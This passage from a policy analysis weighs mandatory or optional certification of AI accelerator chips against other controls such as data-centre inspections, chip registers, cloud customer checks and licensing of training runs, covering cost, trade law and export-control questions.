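The regulator might also have trouble keeping its own rules up to date. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people, a process that includes two 60-day stages. Product samples are exempt, but application forms and record-keeping rules are not. The paper calls this delay unacceptable for licensing AI models and asks Congress for an exemption. A chip certifier could use the same form for many products,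 so the delay would matter mainly when the certifier needed to ask something new.

#### Advantage to incumbents

Large companies can spread the cost of certification over more sales. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model. NVIDIA has sold about two million H200s, so it would have paid $2.50 per chip, while a new company that sold 10,000 chips would pay $500.

The difference is less unfair than it looks, because certification would add only 1% to the small company's design costs. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS, or $50,000 per chip for the same company. Delay is probably the greater danger for a company with only one product, because it earns nothing while it waits. *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for small applicants, which would help with the fee but not the lost sales. The AI Now Institute warns that regulatory hurdles have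 reduced competition among drug companies, and that agencies funded by fees can become too dependent on the companies they review.

#### Buyers who go elsewhere

John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, opposed "blanket mandates" for unproven features in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), saying they might undermine global trust in American chips. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit by presenting themselves as politically neutral. It draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of worries about American control through its software.

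The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that modern GPUs can already prove their identity and configuration to a distant computer, and that a location check would use this function. NVIDIA advertises the function to customers who want to protect their data. Buyers evidently don't object to the technology itself, though they may object to the American government receiving the results.

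How many buyers switch to foreign suppliers would also depend on where the rule applied. A requirement for all chips sold in the United States would cover foreign and American chips equally, so American companies would not lose domestic sales to foreign rivals because of it. A requirement only for American exports would burden only American suppliers, in markets where customers can buy from someone else.

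### The industry's encryption principles

Through the World Semiconductor Council, the chip industries of the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan have agreed on a position about one kind of mandatory certification. The *WSC 2012 Joint Statement* (2013) sets out the council's principle that governments should generally not regulate encryption in widely available commercial products, such as mobile phones, cash machines and DVD players.

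The industry was concerned that governments would use such rules to favour local companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on Japans Participation in TPP* (2013), about the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, complained that some regions required licensing and certification for chips with encryption. The association's later statement, *Global Semiconductor Industry Urges Governments to Prevent Restrictions on Encryption Technology*, named China, Vietnam, India and Russia as countries that had adopted or considered restrictions. It warned of losing "many billions of dollars" in trade but gave no calculation for the figure. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European technology association, cited the principles in comments on China's rules for commercial cryptography.

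These principles matter for AI chips because a location check depends on cryptography, and a law that required one particular design would go against their spirit. But the principles are not law, and an accelerator that costs about $30,000 is not a mass-market product like a DVD player. The industry's better argument is that if Washington makes American chips carry a feature it has approved, it will be harder to object when Beijing demands a different one.

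### Trade rules

A certification rule for imported chips would also have to comply with the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under it, governments may not treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones, and must give foreign suppliers equal access to testing and certification. A technical rule may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose. It should also specify performance instead of design where appropriate, so a requirement to use one American company's security circuit would be hard to defend.

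National security counts as a legitimate purpose. A preamble in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* also recognises that countries may take measures necessary to protect their essential security. A government could try to justify almost any chip rule on security grounds, though it might have to show that a milder rule would not work.

The FCC's recent measures suggest how a dispute might go. The United States notified the WTO of changes to its equipment authorisation programme in December 2025 (WTO, 2025), so it accepts that the agreement is relevant to the programme. The FCC now gives faster review to some products tested in the United States or in reciprocal economies. The Federal Register (2026) explains that the law can compel American laboratories to answer the agency's questions promptly. In May a Chinese ministry spokesperson accused the FCC of stretching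 the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies (China Daily, 2026).

The United States can reasonably defend its laboratory rules, because a Chinese manufacturer can still have its product tested in another country. Its bans on whole classes of foreign-made goods are harder to reconcile with equal treatment, because they bar a product whatever its test results. Global Trade Alert's *FCC updates the Covered List to include foreign-made power inverters* (2026) classifies the July additions as "certainly harmful" to trade.

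Even a clear violation of WTO rules might have few consequences, because a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. Trade law will probably affect how governments write a certification rule more than whether they adopt one.

### A certificate that earns easier exports

A government could also make certification optional and reward the companies that choose it. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposes a "High Security" certificate that the Commerce Department would grant to chip models. The proposal applied to a January 2025 licence exception that let companies in many countries each receive chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, Burga would lower the limit to about 200 for uncertified chips and keep it at 1,700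 for certified ones.

To qualify, a chip would need a way to verify that it had not moved to a prohibited country, a way to make it much less useful for prohibited work, or both. Defeating the feature would have to be expensive, ideally with each extra chip adding to the cost. The chipmaker would have to prove all this, because the department lacks the staff and expertise to test chips alone. Exporters would have to report any tampering, and the department could revoke the certificate if the feature stopped working.

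This design avoids several problems with a universal mandate. Companies could wait until a feature was ready, and officials could set a goal without prescribing the circuit. Burga also argues that if someone defeated the feature, controls would be no weaker than before, because certified chips would only keep the existing limit.

The lower limit might not deter smugglers much on its own. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars to set up. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need six shell companies under the old limit and 50 under the new one. At $5,000 each, the 50 would cost $250,000, or about 0.1% of the value of the chips at Burga's prices. More companies would give investigators more chances to notice something, but the main protection would have to be that smugglers couldn't use certified chips undetected.

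The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that contained this exception. Officials could still add a similar exception to another export rule.

### What the alternatives can observe

A government worried about the use of AI chips could apply its rules at a later stage, when somebody knows more about that use.

| Control | What officials can observe | What they could miss | Does it need certified chips? |
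|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising data centres | The site, its operator, its equipment and its power use | What the machines compute; secret sites | Mostly no |
| Registering chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | How the owner uses it, and who rents it | It needs an identity that nobody can copy |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and how much | Front companies; developers with their own chips | No |
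| Licensing large training runs | The planned size of the run and its safeguards | Runs that nobody declares | Often, to detect undeclared runs |
| Approving models | How the model behaves in tests | Models that nobody submits | Indirectly, for the same reason |

#### Data centres and cloud customers

Very large data centres are hard to hide. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for reports on computing clusters able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Together, these chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A smaller site attracts less attention. Ten thousand H100s, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold, draw only 7 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres.

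An inspector at an authorised site can count the machines, check their serial numbers and include gaming cards that no chip certificate would cover. Inspections would make a certified location feature largely unnecessary there. The feature would be more useful where a government could not send inspectors, or after somebody had removed chips from the site.

CSIS prefers customer checks by cloud providers, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks. A provider knows who pays and how much computing power they use, which a chipmaker cannot know in advance. The US remote-access rule already relies on this kind of information. These checks don't require special chips, but a customer can hide behind a front company, and a developer with its own data centre has no provider to check it.

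#### A register of chips

A register would record each change of owner, much as governments do for cars, so that a chip did not vanish from official records when its first buyer resold it. Inspectors would not have to see every chip. Suppose a company registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. If inspectors asked to see 60 at random, the chance that all 60 were still there would be

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4.6%.

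They would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip was missing. The company could cheat by putting false serial numbers on other chips, so each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity. A laboratory could certify that key before sale. This is a modest requirement, and recent NVIDIA chips already seem to have the necessary features.

#### Training runs and models

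*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get permission before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and again before releasing it. Regulators could then test the model itself, which is much closer to the possible harm than a chip is. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a draft of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a federal minimum for safeguards on powerful models.

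Model approval would remove most of the reason to certify chips for control features if every developer applied honestly, but regulators also have to find the developers that don't apply. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends data-centre inspections, customer checks by cloud providers, and chips that help regulators track and identify them. It also discusses tying a chip's operating licence to a training permit. A regulator would have to certify such chips to trust their reports.

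Detection will also get harder. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities its threshold implied would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. At $30,000 per H100, $1 million buys about 33 chips, which would fit in a small room. If the forecast is roughly right, chip features and data-centre inspections will miss a growing share of the models regulators care about, unless officials lower their thresholds and watch far more people.

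None of these controls would reveal a malicious circuit in an accelerator. A licensed developer could run an approved model in an authorised data centre on a compromised chip, and every inspector could do their job properly without noticing. A government still has to examine the hardware, or refuse to buy from makers it doesn't trust, to guard against that danger.
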